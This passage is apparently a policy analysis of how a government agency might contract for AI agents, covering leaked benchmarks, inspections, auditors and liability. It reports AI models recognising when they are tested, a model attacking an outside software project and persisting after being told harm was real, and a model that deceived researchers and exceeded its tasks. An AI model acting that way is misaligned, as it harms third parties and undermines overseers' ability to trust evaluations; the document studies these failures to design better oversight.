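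Test questions also leak into training data, and the problem has grown. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four publicly available base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. After answering a test question, one of them, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out other questions and answers from the same test that were not in its prompt. It reproduced 96 percent of the problems in a well-known programming test this way. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions across 20 benchmarks, the model's average score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first among the four to last.

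That adjustment is severe, because the model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. The leak may also have been careless rather than deliberate, since test questions circulate widely online. Testing finished models on altered questions avoids the first problem. When researchers slightly changed 89 familiar programming tasks, the scores of two recent models dropped by 13 and 16 percentage points. These tasks measure ability, and nobody has run an equally broad check on safety tests. But a fee tied to safety scores would give sellers the same reason to tune their models to the tests. Keeping the tests secret would make such tuning harder.

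### Tests that the model can recognise

Even a secret test can fail if the model recognizes it as a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 conversations and task records came from tests and which came from real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest among that company's models.

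The researchers got these figures by asking models directly whether they were being tested, which probably overstates how often models notice unprompted. Models' visible reasoning gives a lower estimate, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety document Anthropic published with the model. It reports that the share of tests in which the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during training.

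Whether a model recognises a test matters to a buyer only if this changes its behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' behaviour changed little when they said they were being tested. It also cites other researchers who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. But it reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims from benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

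If the agency had tied its fee to the assessment that the evaluator declined to give, the contract would have needed a rule for tests that produce no verdict. Paying the fee would reward a seller whose model is good at spotting tests, but withholding it would punish the seller for that ability even though the model may be well behaved.

### Replaying an attack

The most detailed public study of one alignment failure examines an accident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing the hacking skills of several models when Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test. During the attack, the model described the project's maintainer as a simulated character. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026) summarises the institute's investigation, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi,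 Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

The researchers restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work, at the point just before it submitted the code, and simulated everything after that so that nobody could be harmed. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

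With about four pieces of added information, the model acknowledged more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside its task, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every run. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, and it still went ahead in 3 of 25 of those runs. Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. A questionnaire about a model's values would therefore be a poor basis for payment.

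Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 invented hacking exercises, each involving an outside party that the model was not supposed to attack.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
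| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A buyer who paid according to the middle column would reward the last two models equally. But GPT-5.5 held back mainly because an attack looked too difficult, so a similar model with more skill might attack. OpenAI's models attacked more often as they became more capable. Also, if each model had about 300 runs, judging by the 0.3 percent figure, each zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 1 percent, even in situations just like these.

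Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about how far training or test awareness explains the improvement. Since a seller and an expert evaluator who worked closely together could not agree on what a falling attack rate meant, an arbitrator in a fee dispute would be unlikely to settle the question.

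GPT-6 Astra posed the opposite problem, stating in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt, in which case the 32 percent figure overstates the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to know that its surroundings are simulated, because Mythos 5 had wrongly believed that its own were.

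### Incident counts, internal evidence and safety cases

The July incident also shows how much an incident rate depends on its definition. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 of 122 runs across several models as having unsanctioned actions, or 8 percent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 for Mythos 5 alone, or 21 percent. Both figures are correct. The institute's security team found the problem by noticing unusual data transfers, which a buyer with weaker monitoring might have missed.

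The number of incidents found also depends on how hard someone looks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases of Claude models gaining access to real outside systems. It had overlooked some records, and found a fourth case only while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. It then widened the search to 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious. A contract that paid for a low incident count would have rewarded Anthropic for stopping after the first search.

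Interpretability might eventually help auditors assess models that behave well only when watched. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple statistical tool could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of six models. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. If this worked reliably on commercial models, an auditor could switch off a model's recognition that it was being tested and see how it behaved.

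Methods that rely on access to a model's internals are not ready to support a payment. The tool scored above 0.7 on the scale that Li and colleagues used, where 0.7 means putting three pairs out of ten in the wrong order. Hua and colleagues also knew what they were looking for, because they had built the behaviour into their model. Sellers of closed models rarely give customers access to the internals, so the seller would usually be producing the evidence that decides its own fee.

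A safety case combines all these kinds of evidence, and its quality depends on theirs. Li and colleagues point out that a safety case built on tests the model can recognise must allow for the possibility that the model may behave differently in use. Writing a safety case does force the seller to state its assumptions, which gives critics specific claims to challenge. But whether the argument succeeds is a matter of judgment, so a fee for a convincing safety case would be an award fee, and award fees have tended to be scored generously.

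### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI acted on these measures despite their weaknesses, even with money at stake. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected a major improvement, especially on tasks without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks.

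The tests could justify that decision because a failed alignment test is much more informative than a passed one. Suppose a well-aligned model fails a test 5 percent of the time, and a misaligned one fails it only 40 percent of the time because it often recognises the test. A buyer who initially thinks the two equally likely should put the chance of misalignment at 89 percent after a failure, and still at 39 percent after a pass.

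But OpenAI set the passing standard and ran the tests itself, and one cancelled release does not show how many flawed models have passed. If a large payment had depended on the same tests, OpenAI would have had a reason to make them easier. With an outside tester, the benefits agency could withhold the performance fee if the model fails, as NASA did with its safety gates, and pay nothing extra for a higher score.

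## Can secret tests, inspections and independent auditors prevent gaming?

An outside tester working for the benefits agency would have to decide how much to tell the seller in advance. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the case for secrecy to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they could not know which parts the examiners would choose.

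### When to announce the test

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares examiners to police who can watch only a few miles of a long road. If the police hide, drivers risk a fine on every mile. They will slow down everywhere if that risk outweighs the time saved by speeding, but otherwise they will speed everywhere. In that case, the police do better to announce where they are, because drivers will at least slow down there. Lazear concludes that examiners should tell pupils who find learning hard exactly what the test requires.

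Suppose there are 20 kinds of hidden instruction, and the agency's tester can try only four of them each half-year. The seller loses $50,000 of its fee for each tested kind that works on the AI agent. If all 20 are equally likely to be tested, leaving one kind undefended costs the seller an average of $10,000 (4/20 × $50,000), so it builds only the defences that cost less than that.

| Cost of each defence | Defences built if all 20 might be tested | If the agency announces the four tests | If the agency draws four from a shorter list |
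|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 20 | 4 | 20 (no need to shorten) |
| $15,000 | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| $30,000 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| $60,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column extends Lazear's logic. When defences cost $15,000, the agency can tell the seller that the four tests will come from a list of 13. The seller's average loss from leaving a listed kind undefended is then about $15,400, slightly more than the cost of defending against it. The agency would need to know roughly what a defence costs, and it should keep the list from the public, since an attacker who saw it would choose one of the seven kinds not on it.

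There is some evidence that teachers respond to predictable tests. *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era* (2014) found that American pupils did better on skills that had made up a larger part of their state's test in earlier years. The study suggests that teachers may have concentrated on those skills, but test writers may also favour skills that schools would emphasise anyway.

Tests are harder to keep secret with a hosted AI service than in a school. The tester's letters pass through the seller's servers, so the seller can read them in its logs and block those exact wordings. The agency therefore has to pay for new wordings every time, and the tests have to resemble ordinary claims closely enough that neither the seller nor the model can pick them out.

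### Hiding the weights

Ederer and colleagues study a buyer who can measure two tasks and wants a balance between them. One task is slightly cheaper for the seller, and only the seller knows which. If the buyer announces equal bonuses, the seller puts all its effort into the cheaper task. The buyer could correct this with a larger bonus for the costlier task if it knew which one that was. Offering a choice of contracts doesn't reveal it, because the seller gains most from the contract that pays extra for the cheaper task.

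The buyer can instead announce that a coin flip, made after the work is done, will decide which task earns the larger bonus. A seller who neglects one task then risks a very small payment. In the simplest version, only the chosen task earns a bonus, *b* per unit. If the dearer task costs λ times as much as the cheaper one, and r again measures how strongly the seller dislikes risk, a seller who does some of both chooses efforts that differ by

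ln(λ) / (r·b)

The table assumes that one task costs 10 percent more than the other.

| Bonus | Dislike of risk (r) | Effort on cheaper task | Effort on dearer task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 on each task, announced | Any | 1.05 | 0 |
| 2.1 on one task, chosen by coin flip | 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| The same coin flip | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| The same coin flip | 0.04 | 1.01 | 0 |

The coin flip works well on a seller who strongly dislikes risk, but it has no effect on one who hardly minds risk and simply responds to the average bonus. A $2 million fee is probably too small to worry a large AI company, so hiding the weights would do little to change its behaviour. Lazear's argument applies even to a seller who cares only about averages, because when the selection is secret, the four tests could check for any of the 20 kinds of failure.

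Ederer and colleagues compare only contracts whose final pay is proportional to measured results. They prove that some open contract of this kind is better than the coin flip if the buyer knows which task the seller prefers, if the seller dislikes risk too little, or if the buyer cares too little about balance. The coin flip is better than any such open contract when the buyer cares enough about balance and one of three things is true: the seller only slightly prefers one task, the seller strongly dislikes risk and the measurements are precise, or spreading pay over both measurements would do little to cancel out their errors. They note that a more complicated open contract could in principle do better than the coin flip but would be hard to describe and understand.

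In all these cases the buyer has to be able to measure both tasks. The agency could use a coin flip to balance resistance to hidden instructions against accuracy on rare cases if it tested both, but not to encourage safety work for which it has no measure. If it did use a coin flip, it could publish the rule and keep only the result secret, so that a suspicious seller could check afterwards that nobody had chosen the weights to reduce its fee.

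### Giving a manipulable score less weight

Sellers can also raise a score that the agency uses to choose between them. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) treats such a score as true quality plus gaming, where gaming increases with the weight the agency gives the score. If every seller gamed equally, the agency could subtract the same amount from each score. But some sellers are better at gaming than others, so a high score may come from either a good product or skilful gaming.

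Suppose gaming at full weight varies between sellers as much as true quality does, and the two are unrelated. The error below is the average squared difference between the buyer's estimate of quality and true quality, scaled so that a buyer who ignores the score has an error of 1.

| Weight on the score | Error | How the buyer arrives at it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Uses the weight that was right before anyone gamed |
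| 0.68 | 0.32 | Keeps re-estimating the weight until it stops changing |
| 0.59 | 0.29 | Commits to the best weight in advance |

If a bidder scores 10 points above average, the agency should treat it as about six points better, a weight of about 0.6. Once the agency commits to that weight, sellers game less, and an analyst using the new data would estimate a weight of about 0.74. That would be a correct reading of the data, but raising the weight would lead sellers to game more again. Frankel and Kartik prove in general that the best weight is below the one a buyer reaches by repeated re-estimation.

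A small buyer gains little from this commitment, because a seller won't cut back on gaming a public benchmark to please one agency. A central purchasing office that buys for hundreds of agencies might have enough influence. The model also assumes that gaming produces nothing useful. If sellers can raise a score partly through real safety work, putting less weight on the score also discourages that work.

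### Paying to inspect safety work

A buyer can inspect the seller instead of relying on scores. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2024) models a seller who privately chooses how much effort to put into the product and whether to take a costly safety step. If the seller skips the safety step, a disaster may occur. The buyer pays the seller a share of the value it receives, or nothing after a disaster or a failed inspection. An inspection reveals whether the seller took the safety step, but not how much effort it put into the product.

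Let T be the payment at stake, k the cost of the safety step and d the chance of a disaster without it. For a given level of effort on the product, the seller takes the step if the chance of an inspection is at least

1 − (1 − k/T) / (1 − d)

Suppose proper security work costs the agency's seller $300,000 a year, and skipping it creates a 1 percent chance of a disaster. With only the $2 million fee at stake, the seller saves $300,000 by skipping the work and risks an average of $20,000. To remove the incentive to skip the work, the agency has to inspect with a probability of at least 14 percent. If an inspection costs $200,000, inspecting at that rate costs an average of about $28,000 a year, which is cheap. Fallah and Jordan prove that when disasters are rare enough, no payment of this kind can get the seller to do the safety work without inspections, even if the seller receives everything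 the product is worth.

Higher pay can replace some inspections, because it gives the seller more to lose. If the agency moved $1 million from the fixed price to the fee, the necessary probability of inspection would fall to 9 percent. When inspections become more expensive, the best contract uses fewer of them and pays the seller more. When the safety step becomes more expensive, the seller's pay also rises, but the probability of inspection can go up or down.

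Fallah and Jordan also consider a buyer with many sellers and a few inspectors. If half the sellers are expensive to inspect but all are otherwise identical, a buyer with enough sellers stops inspecting the expensive half. Those sellers can earn more as a result, which gives sellers a reason to make inspections difficult. An AI company could do this by restricting access to records or insisting on lengthy legal review. The agency can protect itself by settling the terms of access before it signs, and by making the company pay any extra costs its restrictions cause.

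The model assumes that an inspector can tell for certain whether the seller took the safety step. This is reasonable for work that leaves records, such as running a required set of attacks before every update. It is much less reasonable for alignment, since a seller can take every agreed step and still deliver a misaligned AI model. The model also treats a disaster as an infinite loss, so the agency can't use it to work out how much a small reduction in risk is worth.

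### Paying for generated text by its quality

Other contracts aim to stop providers from secretly substituting a cheaper AI model. AI services commonly charge by the token, a short piece of text, so the provider keeps whatever it saves by switching. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) instead ties payment to a quality score from an automatic evaluator. The buyer has to know how often each model earns each score, but needs only an upper limit on how much the models' running costs differ.

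Their main result is that the best contract of this kind works like a statistical test of which model the seller used. A false positive means paying for the cheap model's work, and a false negative means refusing to pay for the expensive model's work. The smallest maximum payment that makes the expensive model worthwhile is

cost difference / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

For the two Claude models in Velasevic and colleagues' data, paying for each solved task gives a false positive rate of 0.50 and a false negative rate of 0.39. The expensive model's chance of being paid is therefore only 0.11 higher, so covering the 18.98 difference in cost requires a payment of 18.98 / 0.11, or about 173 per solution. The buyer would pay an average of 105 per task, nearly four times what the expensive model costs to run, because a single result is such weak evidence of which model produced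 it.

The buyer can reduce this premium by judging many tasks together. If it pays a bonus when at least 56 of 100 tasks succeed, an average payment that just covers the expensive model's cost is enough to get the seller to use that model. But this assumes that the seller uses one model for the whole batch. If the buyer offers the smallest bonus that works under that assumption, a seller who can mix the models would gain by sending roughly a fifth of the tasks to the cheap one.

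The researchers tested their contracts on versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama models. When the buyer didn't know the seller's exact costs, the payment needed for programming tasks rose by about 15 percent. The easier of two programming tests needed the more expensive contract because the models' success rates on it were closer together. For conversation, where GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10, one of the best contracts paid nothing for the lowest score, a basic amount for middle scores and extra for the highest. The researchers acknowledge that benchmark questions are less varied than real requests. The contracts also reward only what the evaluator notices, so a seller could earn the full payment for a model that writes excellent letters but also obeys hidden instructions.

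### Paying for a second look

An accurate evaluation may cost too much to use every time. In *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, the buyer sees the result of a cheap evaluation and then decides whether to pay for a closer one, such as having a programmer read code that has already compiled. The contract specifies which first results lead to a second evaluation, and what the seller receives with and without one. The second evaluator sees more of the result but, unlike Fallah and Jordan's inspectors, does not directly see what the seller did.

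Inspection can cost as much as the buyer would gain from careful work. Suppose careful work costs the seller $1 million and is worth $2 million to the buyer, while careless work costs nothing and is worth nothing. The buyer can't tell the two apart from the first result, and inspecting further costs $1 million. The buyer can get careful work only by paying $1 million to the seller and $1 million for the inspection, which leaves it with no gain.

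In theory, a buyer can keep reducing the cost of random inspections by inspecting less often and paying more when the work passes. Suppose each inspection costs $1 million. If the buyer inspects 1 percent of the time and pays $100 million when the work passes, the seller's average reward is still $1 million, but inspections cost only $10,000 on average. Halving the chance of inspection and doubling the payment would halve that cost again, so there is always a cheaper contract. In practice, no buyer could promise such large payments, and few sellers would accept such terms.

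Garbuz and colleagues show that a best contract exists again under either of two realistic limits. One is that an inspection can lower the payment but never raise it. Under this limit, random inspection saves nothing in the example. A buyer who inspected only half the time would have to promise $2 million to make cheating unprofitable, and would lose money. Random checks are cheap for the benefits agency because its contract already includes a $2 million fee that the seller can lose.

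Inspections are also limited because the buyer can't commit to carrying them out. A buyer who trusts the incentives to work will be tempted to skip the inspection to save money, and a seller who expects that will cheat. The buyer could deal with this by paying a tester in advance and letting the tester decide when to inspect.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026), by the same five researchers, applies the model to AI services. One case used records of three older OpenAI models answering 805 questions. The cheap first signal was whether an answer had more than 250 characters, and the second was a human comparison with a reference answer. Under the best contract, the buyer paid 3 cents for a long answer without human review. Every short answer went to a human judge, and the buyer paid 47 cents if the judge preferred it to the reference. The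 buyer gained $1.00 per question on average, 14 percent more than with the best contract that did not adapt.

This result depends on how those particular models behaved. The cheapest model tended to write longer answers than the best one, so a short answer was a sign of the better model. Once sellers knew the rule, they could instruct any model to write briefly. The contract accounts for sellers switching between the three models, but not for sellers changing the length of the models' answers.

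In a second case, on repairing software, the buyer ran two quick tests and could then run eight more. When tests were cheap, the best contract had the buyer run the extra ones if the repair passed both quick tests. As tests became more expensive, the buyer ran the extra ones only if the repair failed both, and eventually not at all. The agency might likewise want to look more closely at a seller that passes every routine check, as long as closer checks are cheap. The best contract is easy to find when the seller has only a few options, but the researchers prove that even coming close to it is computationally intractable in general.

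*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) applies similar ideas to the AI agent itself, which earns more computing power and authority through verified results. In a simulation, this system reduced the rate of gaming from 33 to 12 percent. But Su programmed the simulated agent to respond to incentives, so the result is weak evidence about real ones. In a separate experiment with two real language models, merely describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success.

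### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

All these contracts assume an honest inspector. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when that assumption fails. The Indian state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an accredited private auditor. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor known for reporting bad results could expect to lose customers.

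The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. In roughly half of them, the researchers and the state regulator changed the auditors' incentives in several ways at once. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards, in what the researchers called back-checks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

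Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but back-checks found that 59 percent did. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year and were more honest under the new one, so hiring better people does not fully explain the improvement.

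The factories also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on a combined index, and the dirtiest ones improved most. This is stronger evidence than anything available on award fees, because factories were randomly assigned to the new system. The experiment cannot show which of the changes mattered most. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

Like penalties for concealed incidents, back-checks deter false reports when the expected penalty at least matches the gain from lying. If pleasing the seller is worth $50,000 in future business and the buyer re-checks one report in five, the auditor's penalty for a false report must be at least $250,000. Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally makes pleasing the seller worth less, so a much smaller penalty is enough.

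Randomness is less useful for deciding which factories to inspect. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a related experiment in which Gujarat's regulator roughly doubled its inspections at randomly chosen factories, and compliance improved only slightly. The paper estimates that inspections reduced pollution about three times as much when officials targeted factories they suspected as when the same number were assigned at random. A buyer of AI should therefore choose the auditor at random, but let the auditor follow up suspicions as well as make some random checks.

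### From self-assessment to certification

The Pentagon has been moving its suppliers from self-assessment to outside certification. By the end of 2017, companies that handled some kinds of sensitive but unclassified information had to follow a standard with 110 security requirements, and they judged their own compliance. In late 2020 the Pentagon began requiring them to submit a score between −203 and 110.

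A supplier called MORSECORP gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. The US Justice Department says MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena. In 2025 the company agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case. One case doesn't show how common such errors are, but it does show that a self-reported score can be very wrong.

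The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which began to appear in contracts in November 2025, adds outside checks in stages.

| Level | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic ones | The supplier, every year |
| 2 | 110 | The supplier or, for most contracts with sensitive information, an accredited outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | The same 110 and 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

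From November 10, 2026, the rule generally requires outside certification at the second level for new contracts. A supplier can get a conditional certificate with a score of 88, but must fix the remaining problems within 180 days. A senior official at the company also confirms each year that it still complies, which makes it easier to prosecute false statements.

Compared with the Gujarat experiment, this reform is incomplete, because the supplier still chooses and pays the assessor. The Pentagon estimated the bill at roughly $100,000 for a small company. The rules forbid assessors from certifying companies they have helped to prepare, and an accreditation body can remove bad assessors. The Pentagon can also carry out its own assessment, which overrides the certificate. If it did this often and at random, assessors would have much the same reason to be honest as the back-checks gave auditors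 in Gujarat.

The programme is too new for anyone to know whether certified suppliers suffer fewer break-ins. It would also be hard to copy for AI. An assessor can check whether a company requires two forms of identification at login, but no list like the programme's 110 practices would establish that a model is aligned. A three-year certificate would still be valid after many versions of the model had been replaced.

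### Assessors inside the AI companies

Some AI companies have begun to give outsiders internal access. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

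| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the assessor | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Who publishes | METR, without a company veto | Each assessor independently |
| What the company can hold back | Narrow redactions | Confidential information; it can also request delays |

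These arrangements reduce the cost of inspection. In Fallah and Jordan's model, that cost is why a seller is likely to escape inspection. An outsider who can read internal records and talk to engineers may also notice problems that no test was designed to find.

The companies still chose their assessors, as the factories in Gujarat did. METR has said it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes one source of pressure, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. It still depends on the companies for access, and a company that dislikes its reports could decline to renew that access. Goodfire is a commercial company whose investors include Anthropic, so it could have reasons both to be harsh on OpenAI and to keep it as a partner. A buyer should ask each assessor how much of its income comes from the companies it examines or from their competitors.

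Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners have legal powers, and a bank cannot send them away, but their official status does not make them consistent. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) studied American banks that state and federal examiners inspected in turn. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners, although both used the same rating system. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which could make its findings easier to compare, but a buyer would learn more if two assessors separately examined the same question at the same company.

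The benefits agency can reasonably use these reports to decide which sellers to consider, but it should not treat a favourable report as proof that its own AI agent is safe. The assessors examine a company and its models, not the way one agency uses them. Tying the $2 million fee to the reports would give the seller a reason to narrow the assessors' scope or seek more redactions. The agency could require the seller to tell it promptly when an assessor's access ends or a report is delayed, and to let the agency read redacted passages in confidence. To check the AI agent itself, the agency could join other buyers of the same system in a fund that pays for audits, assigns the auditors at random and repeats some of their tests. A government agency may also be able to have public experts test the model.

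## Can the seller be made to bear the cost of a rare disaster?

Audits will miss some failures, and the worst of them could do damage many times larger than a $2 million fee. The agency could try to make the seller pay for that damage. A seller who cares only about money takes a precaution if it costs less than the penalty it can expect to avoid, so the agency needs

**penalty ≥ yearly cost of care / fall in the yearly probability of a disaster**

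Suppose care costs the seller $1 million a year and lowers the yearly risk of a disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. To make care worthwhile for the seller, the penalty must be at least $100 million, five times the contract's yearly price. If the agency could trace only half of all disasters to the seller, the penalty would have to be at least $200 million.

A bonus for accident-free years would have to be just as large. A careless seller has a 90 percent chance of getting through five years without a disaster, and a careful one has a 95 percent chance. If the agency first thought the seller was equally likely to be careless or careful, five years without a disaster should raise its estimate of the chance that the seller is careful from 50 to 51 percent. The bonus would have to exceed $100 million to make care worthwhile for the seller, and the agency would pay it to a careful seller 95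 percent of the time.

### Sellers who cannot pay

The most a seller can lose depends on its assets, the law and the contract. Economists call this cap limited liability. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. A firm with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 judgment as if it were for $30,000.

If x is spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident and L the loss, the best level of care minimises x + p(x)·L. A risk-neutral firm whose assets y are less than L minimises x + p(x)·y instead, so it takes too little care, and none if y is small enough. It may also enter a business it should have stayed out of, because its victims would bear most of the losses.

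The legal rule also affects how much the seller must own before care is worthwhile. Under strict liability, the AI seller pays for any disaster it causes, and it needs assets of about $100 million to justify spending the $1 million on care. Under a negligence rule, a careful seller owes nothing even if a disaster happens. Care then removes the whole 2 percent risk of paying, so assets of $50 million are enough. But the court must be able to tell whether the seller took care, which is easier after a disaster, when investigators can search the seller's records, than in an ordinary year.

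Many AI contracts cap the seller's liability far below its assets. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other large developers offer similar terms, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. For the benefits agency, the limit would be $20 million, so the seller would have reason to spend only $200,000 on care. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so a company of its size could pay a $100 million penalty if a contract allowed one, but a small firm that builds on someone else's model probably could not.

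A seller close to bankruptcy may take even more risk. Suppose it will be $500,000 short of what it owes unless it saves the $1 million it normally spends on care. It will certainly fail if it pays for the care, but has a 98 percent chance of surviving the year if it doesn't. No penalty on the company can deter its owners from skipping the care, because they already get nothing if the company fails. An agency that worries about safety should therefore monitor its seller's accounts.

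### Reaching a deeper pocket

When the firm that caused the harm can't pay, the law sometimes makes its owners or lenders pay instead. In 1986 a US court held a Maryland bank liable for cleaning up a polluted site because the bank effectively owned the site when the pollution was discovered.

In *The Benefits of Extended Liability*, Hiriart and Martimort (2005) asked when holding a firm's partner liable for accidents makes them less likely. In their model, a firm with no money does risky work for a richer partner, such as a parent company or a client. A regulator rewards the firm for avoiding accidents but cannot see its contract with the partner. A partner with most of the bargaining power will try to recover part of that reward by paying the firm less when no accident happens, which weakens the firm's reason to take care. Putting the partner's money at risk discourages it from cutting the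 firm's pay in this way.

How well this works depends on how much the partner can lose. Until the partner's wealth reaches a certain level, increasing it does not increase care. Above that level, care rises with the partner's wealth until a second threshold, after which more wealth makes no difference. If the firm has most of the bargaining power, the regulator can achieve the best attainable level of care without relying on the partner's money.

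Lenders are a harder case. Pitchford argued in 1995 that a lender in a competitive market will recover its expected liability by charging the firm more in years without an accident, which leaves the firm with less to gain from avoiding one. Tirole adds that guarantors may also be unable to pay. These results are all theoretical, and their predictions differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about who has the bargaining power.

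If the agency bought from a start-up that builds on a large developer's model, it could ask the developer to guarantee the start-up's liability. There are few such developers, so the start-up probably has little bargaining power. Hiriart and Martimort find that making a wealthier partner liable helps most in this situation, but the developer's stronger position also lets it refuse. CSIS reports that even large companies accept terms from AI developers that they would reject from other suppliers.

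### Money held back or pledged

The agency could also secure money before anything goes wrong, or at least agree on who will pay.

| Instrument | What it reaches | Most the agency could recover | Likely effect on bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying each year's fee five years late | Failures that come to light within five years | $10 million, once five fees have built up | About $760,000 a year, if the seller's capital costs 10 percent |
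| Clawback of the last five fees | The same, if the seller still has the money | $10 million | Small, because the seller can use the money meanwhile |
| $100 million performance bond | Provable breaches, even by a bankrupt seller | $100 million | Perhaps $1 million to $3 million a year, and fewer bidders |
| Warranty | Measurable shortfalls in the service | Usually a repair or refund | The expected cost of repairs and refunds |
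| Indemnity | Claims that other people bring against the agency | Whatever the cap and the seller's assets allow | The expected cost of claims |
| Required liability insurance | Harms within the policy's terms | $25 million to $50 million from specialist insurers | The premium, and fewer bidders |

Late payment suits failures that take months to surface, such as a pattern of wrongly refused claims, but it is a poor way to deter rare disasters. If the agency held back $10 million, the seller would spend at most $100,000 a year on precautions, yet it would charge about $760,000 a year more for the delay. The agency would earn back only part of that in interest. The seller also can't lose more than its fee, as with the fee cuts at US nuclear sites.

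A clawback is cheaper because the seller is paid on time, but the seller may no longer have the money when the agency asks for it back. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated that the top five executives of Bear Stearns received about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and that the top five at Lehman Brothers received about $1 billion. Both banks collapsed in 2008.

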